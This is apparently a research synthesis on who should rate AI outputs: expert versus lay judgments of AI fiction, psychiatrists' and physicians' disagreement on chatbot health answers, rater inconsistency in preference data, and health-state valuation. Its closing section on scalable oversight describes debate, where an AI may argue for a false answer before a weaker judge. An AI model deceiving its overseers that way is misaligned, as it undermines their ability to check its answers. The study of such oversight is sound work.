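The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, here the AI version's odds by the human version's. If readers picked the AI version 60% of the time, its odds would be 60/40, or 1.5, the human version's would be 40/60, or 0.67, and the ratio would be 2.25. A ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human version.

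This ratio makes preferences look larger than they are. A win for one version is always a loss for the other, so the ratio is the square of the AI version's ordinary odds. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing as six- to eight-fold, but those readers picked the human version on quality about 73% of the time, a little under three times as often as the AI version. The general readers picked the AI version about 57% of the time.

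The trained readers picked GPT-4o's and Gemini's versions only 19% of the time each, but Claude's 43% of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split. GPT-4o did best with the general readers, at 62%. The two groups differed by 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and 16 on Claude.

Pooling the judgments would have hidden this, as it did with the mixed group of lay raters and experts. The trained readers supplied only 450 of the 3,300 quality judgments at this stage, so the AI versions won about 53% overall.

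### How far readers in each group agreed

For judgments of quality, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. When each choice is counted only as "human" or "AI", two trained readers picked the same version about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%.

The general readers' average verdict can still be reliable, because 19 of them judged each pair, compared with three trained readers. A rough calculation from the two kappas puts the reliability of the average verdict at 0.62 for the general readers and 0.68 for the trained ones. A developer could therefore get a fairly repeatable verdict from either group, but the two verdicts would often differ.

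Pay may explain part of the difference in agreement. The trained readers earned $7.50 per quality comparison, and the general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations, but someone could pass both checks without reading closely.

### Training a model on an author's books

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into that author's prose. They left the passage that readers would later see out of the training data.

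The trained readers' preference reversed. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI version won, with the odds ratio in brackets:

| Readers | Quality, prompted | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, prompted | Style, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The prompted figures average three models, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o. For GPT-4o alone, trained readers' preference for the AI version on quality rose from 19% with prompting to 58% after fine-tuning, and general readers' preference rose from 62% to 70%.

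Fine-tuning also made the prose harder to identify as machine-written. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted pairs, trained readers tended to reject passages that Pangram rated as machine-like, while general readers slightly favoured them on quality. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices.

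The trained readers' agreement on quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning. Their preferences were now split fairly evenly between the AI and human versions, but they largely agreed on which AI versions were better than the human ones and which were worse. The detector missed nearly all of these AI passages, so the readers' agreement probably didn't depend on recognizing machine writing.

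The reversal is based on only 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model. Readers compared each passage with three human versions. The reported margins of error account for the same reader judging many pairs, but not for the chance that another 30 passages would have produced different results. Results also varied by author. Across both groups of readers, the AI version won 92% of quality comparisons for Cheryl Strayed and 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro.

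The researchers also regenerated any AI passage that copied the original's wording or left out part of the scene, and they used GPT-4o to correct grammar and inconsistencies.

### Two papers, one experiment

A second paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred AI writing in 62% once the AI was fine-tuned. This should not count as a replication, because the paper covers the same 28 writers, 50 authors and numbers of pairs as the first, and reports identical kappas for the trained readers.

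The percentages differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict of three trained readers on each pair instead of each reader's judgment separately. Majority voting magnifies a preference. If three readers independently pick the human version 73% of the time, the majority will pick it about 82% of the time.

The lay samples differ more. The 2026 paper and the first version of the 2025 paper each have 131 lay judges, five for each pair. The revised version of the 2025 paper has 516 and refers to an expanded sample, which probably includes the original 131. Trained and lay readers in the smaller sample did not differ significantly after fine-tuning, so the groups appeared to have converged, but a gap of about 12 points on quality remained in the larger sample.

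The 2026 paper adds an account of the readers' reasons. Lay judges often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. The trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and discussed narrative voice, imagery and what a character's actions revealed. They often picked out the same details. For example, two who judged an imitation of Annie Ernaux both faulted one version for explaining too much and quoted the other version's line about not knowing what yogurt was.

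Chakrabarty also interviewed 21 of the writers after showing each up to 15 comparisons that AI had won. In five of these, the interviewee had picked the AI version over another writer's work. Several said they had lost confidence in their ability to recognise AI prose. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so had chosen the easier passage over the more distinctive one. Others decided that the value of writing lay in the process or in contact with the author. One said that readers buy a book expecting that "there's another mind at work on the other side".

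These reactions don't show that the blind judgments were wrong, and the researchers had selected cases in which AI won. But a blind comparison measures only what people think of the words, so it leaves out part of what a reader wants if she also cares who wrote them.

### What each kind of reader rewards

Earlier experiments had reached conflicting conclusions about AI fiction. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) proposed that readers' differing priorities explain much of the conflict. They combined five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher. They recorded how heavily each model relied on each feature, and sorted the readers into two groups so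 that those with similar patterns were together.

The sorting used no information about the readers' backgrounds, but it largely separated lay people from experts. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability, varied vocabulary and elaborate sentences, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to the range of themes, variation in sentence length, the variety of rhetorical devices and the story's emotional arc. The stories experts favoured tended to be less cheerful, change mood more and have looser links between neighbouring sentences. Creative writing students fell into both groups.

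On this account, an audience prefers AI writing when the prose has the features that audience values. Business students preferred AI film synopses to human ones 58% of the time. Literary professionals preferred AI stories to stories from *The New Yorker* only 2% of the time, and critics preferred GPT-4's synopses to those of the novelist Patricio Pron 13% of the time.

Those results are hard to attribute to the readers alone, because the groups never read the same stories. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, and the human versions came from public film databases rather than from acclaimed authors. Readers can show a preference for rhetorical variety only if the texts differ in it, and texts of 80 words have little room to differ. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that "expert" means something slightly different in each dataset.

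In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, both groups judged the same pairs and still disagreed, which provides the missing control. The lay judges' comments about ease of reading also fit the pattern that Marco and colleagues found. The complaint about Wallace fits less well, because the lay group in the study by Marco and colleagues seemed to like longer sentences. That group may have liked moderately long ones, since the AI synopses averaged 28 words a sentence and the human ones 25.

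### Sharper perception, shared schooling or different wishes

The trained readers may simply notice more. The best evidence is the style comparisons, in which both groups saw the original and chose the version closer to it, so personal taste should have mattered less. With prompted AI, the trained readers usually chose the human version, with a kappa of 0.58, while the general readers split almost evenly. After fine-tuning, the general readers also had a clear preference, so they could apparently do the task when the difference was large enough.

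The detector's scores are further evidence that the trained readers were responding to something real in the prompted passages. Like the key in Hume's barrel, this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But a machine-like quality, unlike a factual error in a medical answer, isn't necessarily a fault. The general readers may have missed it, or they may have noticed it and not minded.

The trained readers' preferences could have come from their shared schooling. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s, and one trained reader praised a human passage for showing where the AI version told. One writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that students arrive having read "all the same books", and another compared the homogenising effect of AI with that of MFA programmes. The same 28 people wrote and judged the human passages, so they may have been rewarding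 habits that they and their colleagues had learned together.

A kappa of 0.41 or 0.67 doesn't show whether trained readers agree because they perceive the same qualities in the writing or because they were taught the same standards. Agreement among Mill's judges would likewise be weak evidence if they had all had the same education. High agreement does make it unlikely that the readers were careless or following purely personal tastes.

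Some evidence suggests that the preference extends beyond American writing programmes. The critics who compared Pron with GPT-4 included scholars and editors working in Spanish, and in the analysis by Marco and colleagues, most of these critics fell into the same group as the American professionals. But both sets of experts had compared AI with acclaimed authors, and literary education in different countries may teach similar standards.

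The groups may also want different things from a text. The instructions listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as the criteria for quality, and defined coherence as how well the ideas flow together. A general reader who chose the version that flowed better was therefore following them. The trained readers went beyond the instructions by paying attention to voice and imagery, or at least applied a demanding standard of effectiveness.

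Still, fine-tuning made GPT-4o's prose more attractive to both groups, so their preferences can't be completely opposed. The change was much larger among the trained readers, perhaps because fine-tuning removed qualities that bothered them and that the general readers either liked or didn't notice.

The reversal shows that trained readers don't always prefer a human author's words, and that their verdict on prompted chatbots doesn't apply to AI writing in general. It doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, because fine-tuning on admired books could have removed real flaws, matched the conventions the readers had learned, or supplied a voice they happened to enjoy. Several of the imitated authors, including George Saunders and Jhumpa Lahiri, have degrees from creative writing programmes themselves.

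Researchers could plant a definite fault in a passage, such as a narrator who mentions something she couldn't yet know, and see which readers notice it. That would test perception without asking anyone what good writing is. They could also recruit people who have read widely for decades but never studied writing. If those readers sided with the MFA group, shared schooling would be a less likely explanation for that group's judgments.

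A developer can choose readers according to what the user wants. Someone preparing a story for an MFA application has good reason to want the trained readers' opinion. General readers may be a better guide for a user who wants a story to read on the train, but one general reader's choice predicts another's only slightly better than chance. Asking that user which books they enjoy would probably help more than either group's judgments.

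## Whether experts agree with one another and raters with themselves

Developers who defer to experts assume that the experts agree with one another, while those who count lay people's preferences assume that those preferences will be much the same next week. Reliability studies test these assumptions by having several people judge the same answers, or one person judge them twice.

Both tests are necessary because disagreement between people can look the same as inconsistency within each person. Suppose 80 of every 100 psychiatrists always choose Answer B to the antidepressant question and 20 always choose Answer A. Two psychiatrists drawn at random will agree about 68% of the time. If instead every psychiatrist chose at random, picking B 80% of the time and A the rest, two of them would still agree 68% of the time. A developer could tell these situations apart only by asking the same people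 again. Psychiatrists with settled views would all repeat their choice, while those choosing at random would change it 32% of the time.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

The study closest to the antidepressant question is by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, and varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, giving 360 answers.

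Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors: the severity of any harm, its likelihood, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained a chatbot's limits. They didn't know which model had written which answer. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together studying the scales and discussing practice ratings.

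The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and anything below 0.40 is poor under the guideline that Jafari and colleagues used. Averaging their three scores raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.56. To reach 0.75, the guideline's threshold for excellent agreement, a developer would have to average scores from about eight such psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries.

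Disagreement was greater on some of the most dangerous topics. When the user had suicidal thoughts, the psychiatrists' scores were 0.60 points from their shared average, compared with 0.46 points for ADHD. In the detailed results, hallucinations (0.602) rank just above suicide (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566). This differs from the abstract, which lists suicide and self-harm as producing more disagreement than any other category.

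Some psychiatrists were also consistently stricter than others. The most lenient gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest 3.64. On boundaries, their averages were 3.82 and 2.13 on a five-point scale. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries.

In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. The most lenient put safety first and generally passed answers that couldn't hurt anyone. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure. The strictest emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, this psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only when it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied on boundaries if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be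 therapy.

Psychiatrists with these outlooks could easily disagree about Answer B, which warns the antidepressant user about stopping suddenly. The safety-first psychiatrist would probably approve of the warning. The one concerned with help-seeking might worry that a brisk tone would discourage the user from calling her prescriber, and the strictest might mark B down for not mentioning that it came from an AI.

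### What three raters can establish

Three raters are enough to show that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement, and Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof of that. They can't say how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, because only one person represented each outlook and all three had trained in the United States. They also can't fully separate a rater's outlook from a personal habit of scoring high or low.

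The psychiatrists explained their scores only after they had finished scoring, so some explanations may be rationalisations. None of them scored an answer twice, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent, although one who gave the same score 332 times was not scoring erratically.

The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. The rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so if the psychiatrist followed it, they considered the answers safer than their colleagues did. Jafari and colleagues' conclusion that this psychiatrist saw the most danger is therefore doubtful.

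The statistics may also exaggerate the problem for preference learning. Like the weighted kappa in the empathy experiment, the intraclass correlation used here and Krippendorff's alpha count a difference in leniency as disagreement, even between raters who would prefer the same answer. Alpha was −0.20 for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues took to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. A steady gap in leniency can produce the same figure. The strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where the most lenient gave a 4, but also gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

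The psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more if the researchers had asked them to choose the better of two answers. But the strictest psychiatrist gave nearly every answer the same score on boundaries, so nearly every pair would have been a tie for that psychiatrist.

### Why raw and corrected agreement differ

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations were desirable or undesirable. Physicians' agreement on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, ranged from 55% to 75%. These are raw percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the psychiatrists' correlations, and the higher numbers don't mean OpenAI's clinicians were several times as reliable.

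The tasks differed. Two clinicians who would score an answer 3 and 5 might both call it desirable, which would count as full agreement. Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. Suppose two clinicians judge the same 100 answers and each calls five undesirable, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the answers but on none of the undesirable ones, and their kappa is about −0.05.

OpenAI doesn't give the share of answers that its clinicians found undesirable. If they found half undesirable, agreement of 71–77% corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they found a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the reliability as "fair", but that word means a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 on one common scale and 0.40 to 0.59 in the guideline in the psychiatry study.

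In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench's published data, in which 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. Nearly all cases had two physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases and so agreed on 77.5%. Physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement (0.77² + 0.23²). These figures give a kappa of (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

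Agreement can be this low outside chatbot evaluation too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual in which clinicians, even with structured criteria, reached a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression.

### Missing details and uncertain medicine

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from inconsistency. Physicians did not agree detectably more or less when working within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged.

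Other physicians had already labeled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

This is likely because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled, but fill in missing details differently. One of the three psychiatrists said of judging a response, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The woman who asks whether she can just stop her antidepressant hasn't named the drug or the dose, or said how often she has relapsed. Raters who knew these things would probably agree more about how firm the warning should be. The improvement might be modest, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

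Much of the rest could be physicians' inconsistency with themselves, which HealthBench can't measure because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. The pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

### Experts who judge proposals

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine specialists in language technology and IT scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't say how many scores this covers, and the percentages would fit as few as eight, so the result shows that experts can change their minds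 but not how often they do.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tried to get a small language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. If experts can't fully state the standards they use, the lists of criteria that professionals now write for AI companies will leave out part of their judgment.

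There are more ordinary explanations, however. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, and the researchers added those criteria to the model with a technique designed for changing stored facts. The model's average accuracy on innovativeness was only 4%, while random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time. This suggests a problem with the model more than anything unusual about the experts.

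Agreement is higher when researchers select clear cases. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Partners might agree only because one had persuaded the other, so Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair.

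Before discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Among judgments made with strong confidence, however, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were sound, though the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

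The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored both proposals with strong confidence and at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that person's preference on an estimated 77% of the 85 pairs that Baig and colleagues could check. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%. The human figure is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to combine two people's scores.

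The 77% is therefore the agreement rate on pairs chosen for being clear, and the 53% is a better guide to how often these researchers agree on an ordinary pair. A developer could filter psychiatrists' judgments in the same way and get more consistent training data, but it would lose many of the difficult questions it had hired psychiatrists to judge.

### Why general raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) examined why people prefer different answers, using two datasets. In MultiPref, even the two experts judging an item disagreed about half the time. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five raters. Raters favoured opposite answers, with at least one preference more than slight, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

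The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one for each pair. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
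| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters could reasonably prefer either. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and both answers interpreted the request reasonably. In one, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions.

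Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. Reward models trained in the usual way still tended to predict a clear winner when raters disagreed, much as they did when raters agreed.

The researchers inferred the causes themselves and agreed with one another moderately well (a kappa of just under 0.6). They could easily see that one answer was longer, but might easily miss a medical omission. If Answer B is longer because it includes the withdrawal warning, they could attribute disagreement over A and B to length when some raters didn't know that the warning mattered. Their analysis also compares different people, so it can't show whether one person's preference for short answers stays the same from day to day.

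### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data contain many non-attitudes.

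In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The user had written "Hello", and the chatbot had replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. The reply about West, for example, might seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

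They examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater's score for an identical answer had changed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as apparent confusion or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to the contradictions they found. The raters were judging answers within whole conversations, so an earlier exchange may explain some of the changes.

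A second dataset, *PluriHarms*, can be used to test whether wording changes a person's ratings. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. Most people rated the pairs reasonably consistently. Their two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person, however, gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about maximising its power.

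The paper's main practical claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a smaller figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. The more consistent half's verdict differed from the whole group's on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and the less consistent half's differed on 11. The published percentage probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Only the 17 reversals result from removing inconsistent raters, and they came from removing half the raters, not just the least consistent few.

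It is also doubtful that these raters were contradicting themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied across prompts on one theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written prompts of differing severity, so a careful person who rates a mild question about self-harm low and a dangerous one high could look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything on the subject at 90 would look consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the other half would produce a better reward model.

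Repeating questions is a more direct test, and it costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeated judgments add $250 to a $5,000 job.

### Telling the causes apart

Kraus and Kroll advise developers to fix disagreement that is noise and keep disagreement that is signal. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds a classification by source, which may be the material, the task or the raters. In practice a developer has to distinguish at least four situations, because each calls for a different response:

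| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A reliable reference shows that some raters have a fact wrong | Correct the label, or hire people who know the subject |
| Unclear instructions | Raters explain "better" in different ways | Rewrite the question or split it into parts |
| No settled preference | A rater's choice changes on repetition or with trivial rewording | Allow "no preference", and discard or discount the judgment |
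| Principled disagreement | Raters know the facts, understand the question and repeat their choices | Keep the different judgments, with the reasons for them |

Suppose a developer goes back to the eight lay raters who chose Answer A. Two of them choose B when they see the same pair a week later. Three others stick with A but say, when asked, that stopping an antidepressant suddenly has no ill effects. One thought "better" meant "kinder". The remaining two know about withdrawal and still think reassurance matters more to this user. Of the eight identical votes, only these last two reflect a considered preference on the question the developer meant to ask.

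Repeating the question would have identified only the two who switched. A rater who always reads "better" as "kinder", or who is always mistaken about withdrawal, will give the same answer every time, so the developer also has to check what raters know and ask how they understood the task.

When experts disagree on principle, more training may not be the right response. Jafari and colleagues worry that longer discussions would lead psychiatrists to conform to the group instead of giving their own professional judgment. They suggest that experts state their outlook before they start, so that developers can record it with their scores. A crisis line could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't choose an outlook so easily, because it may be unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious.

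Experts who score an answer differently may still agree on how to improve it. One psychiatrist would want Answer B to be warmer, and another would want it to remind the user that they are talking to an AI. A developer could make both changes, keep the warning, and ask all three psychiatrists whether they would accept the result.

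## Studies that inform lay people before asking for their judgment

If lay raters choose Answer A because they have never heard of antidepressant withdrawal, a developer can tell them about it and ask again instead of replacing them with psychiatrists. This is a practical way to approximate informed desire, which is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. Health economists have tried it because they need to know how bad various illnesses are, and most of the people they ask have never had them. More recently, AI researchers have tested whether lay people can judge difficult answers after hearing arguments from chatbots.

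### Putting a number on a state of health

Health services have to compare treatments that do different things, such as relieving pain and prolonging life. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies a length of time by a value for the person's health during that time. Perfect health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0.

The time trade-off is one common way to find the value. An interviewer describes a condition and asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years with the condition. Suppose a healthy woman thinks ten years with severe arthritis would be as good as six years in full health. Her value for severe arthritis is 6/10, or 0.6, so ten years with it amount to six QALYs.

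By her answer, a drug that cured the arthritis for those ten years would gain four QALYs. At £80,000, it would cost the health service £20,000 per QALY. If a man who has severe arthritis gives it a value of 0.84, the same cure would gain only 1.6 QALYs by his answer, at £50,000 per QALY. But a drug that kept someone with arthritis alive for ten more years would gain 8.4 QALYs by his answer and six by hers. Asking people who cope well with a condition can therefore weaken the case for curing it and strengthen the case for prolonging life with it.

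### How far patients and the public differ

In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) combined 30 studies that asked both patients and other people to value health states. With the time trade-off, patients' values were 0.05 higher on average, which adds up to half a QALY over ten years. The gap was 0.24 when patients valued their own health and other people imagined it, though this figure is based on only three estimates. It was only 0.02 when both groups valued the same written description.

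Patients may know things about their own lives that a short description leaves out. Peeters suggests another explanation, that people value a state of health more once it is theirs, much as they do with possessions.

An earlier review, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006), combined 33 articles and concluded that health services could use either group's values. Peeters thinks the conflicting results may be partly due to newer studies and to the earlier review counting several estimates from the same people.

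Small average gaps can also hide larger differences between particular conditions. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* followed 4,683 people for 18 months after a fracture. Their values agreed well with the only other value set based on patients' own experience but poorly with every set based on imagined health.

Peeters also compared patients with professionals and relatives. On a simple rating scale, members of the public gave lower values than patients, while professionals and relatives gave values similar to the patients', probably because they had seen how patients lived. This contrast disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons, so it is weak evidence in the psychiatrist's favour. Peeters excluded studies of mental illness, so the figures don't show how depressed people's values would compare with anyone else's.

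In *Whom should we ask?* (2020), Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues reviewed 82 papers that argued for relying on either patients' judgments or the public's. Supporters of patients often say that healthy people forget how much others adapt. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up a wheelchair sport, get better at using the abilities he still has, or come to care about other things. Healthy people also tend to focus on an illness's worst effects and the initial shock. Supporters of the public reply that adaptation distorts patients' judgments, which is again the worry about adaptive preferences.

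The kinds of adaptation should be treated differently. If the former cyclist has become skilled with a wheelchair, healthy people who ignore this are making a factual mistake about his life. But if he has merely stopped hoping for things he would still enjoy, his high rating is weaker evidence that he is doing well.

### Hearing from patients first

Health economists can try to combine the two groups' advantages by letting the public hear from patients before answering. In *The effect of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart-Cowan (2010) asked 200 members of the public to value three levels of rheumatoid arthritis and played them recordings of patients discussing how they had adapted. The average value for severe arthritis rose by 0.17, but reactions varied widely (standard deviation 0.34). Younger and healthier people were more likely to raise their values.

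People might change an answer just because an interviewer asks for it twice. *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values* describes a check for this. One group valued the conditions both before and after hearing the recordings, and another group valued them only after. The first group's revised values did not differ significantly from the second group's values, so having answered before seems to have made little difference.

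Discussion without new information had a much less consistent effect. In *The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2019), 57 members of the public met in small groups for about two hours. They valued six health states, thought about how each would affect things like dignity and relationships, discussed their views and valued the states again. On average, 75% of participants changed their value for a given state, mostly by more than 0.1. But roughly as many values fell as rose, and no state's average moved by more than 0.06.

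The recordings of the meetings suggest why. Participants reached agreement in only five of 33 disagreements. They usually accepted that another person's experience had been different and kept their own opinion. They rarely learned facts from each other, though one participant who had assumed that doctors could control extreme pain heard from another that they often can't. The study also had no group that valued the states twice without a discussion, so some of the individual changes could be ordinary inconsistency in how people answer a hard question a second time.

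In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, members of British focus groups thought patients' answers were more accurate than theirs but were often unwilling to change their own. They said facts were more likely to persuade them than emotional accounts. Sidgwick would probably have objected, since he wanted people's forecasts to be emotional as well as factual.

### Which values governments use

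England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, requires values from a representative sample of the public. Its Dutch counterpart does too, and an American expert panel recommended this in 1996. Sweden's pricing agency instead prefers the values of people who have the condition.

*Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* reports that EuroQol, the foundation behind the questionnaire that NICE uses, argues that taxpayers' values should count because they pay for health care. It also reports the Swedish agency's argument that patients know their condition best and that the values should reflect how they have adapted to it.

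The taxpayers' argument is about who has the authority to spend public money, while the Swedish argument is about who is more likely to be right. The taxpayers' argument would hold even if patients judged their health perfectly. Only the Swedish argument applies to a chatbot user who asks about her own antidepressant, because she isn't spending anyone else's money.

The choice of sample has large effects even among members of the public. NICE had relied on values from the early 1990s, and its evidence review (NICE, 2026) examined a new set based on interviews with about 1,200 people (NICE, 2025). Applied to 39 past decisions, the new values cut the cost per QALY of cancer drugs by a median of 12%. They raised it by 59% for drugs that relieve other conditions without prolonging life, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis. A migraine drug that had cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost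 about £32,000. NICE confirmed the change in August (Lamb, 2026). The questionnaire and the statistical methods also changed, so these results don't show how much public opinion changed.

### Helping non-experts judge difficult answers

In AI research, some raters need informing because they can't tell whether a model's answer is correct. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors scalable oversight. In an early experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable chatbot about hard test questions. People who used the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or unaided people.

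Debate is a more elaborate method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the early results on debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without a hidden text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. Debate seems to help mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, just as a psychiatrist knows things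 that lay raters don't when they judge an answer about withdrawal.

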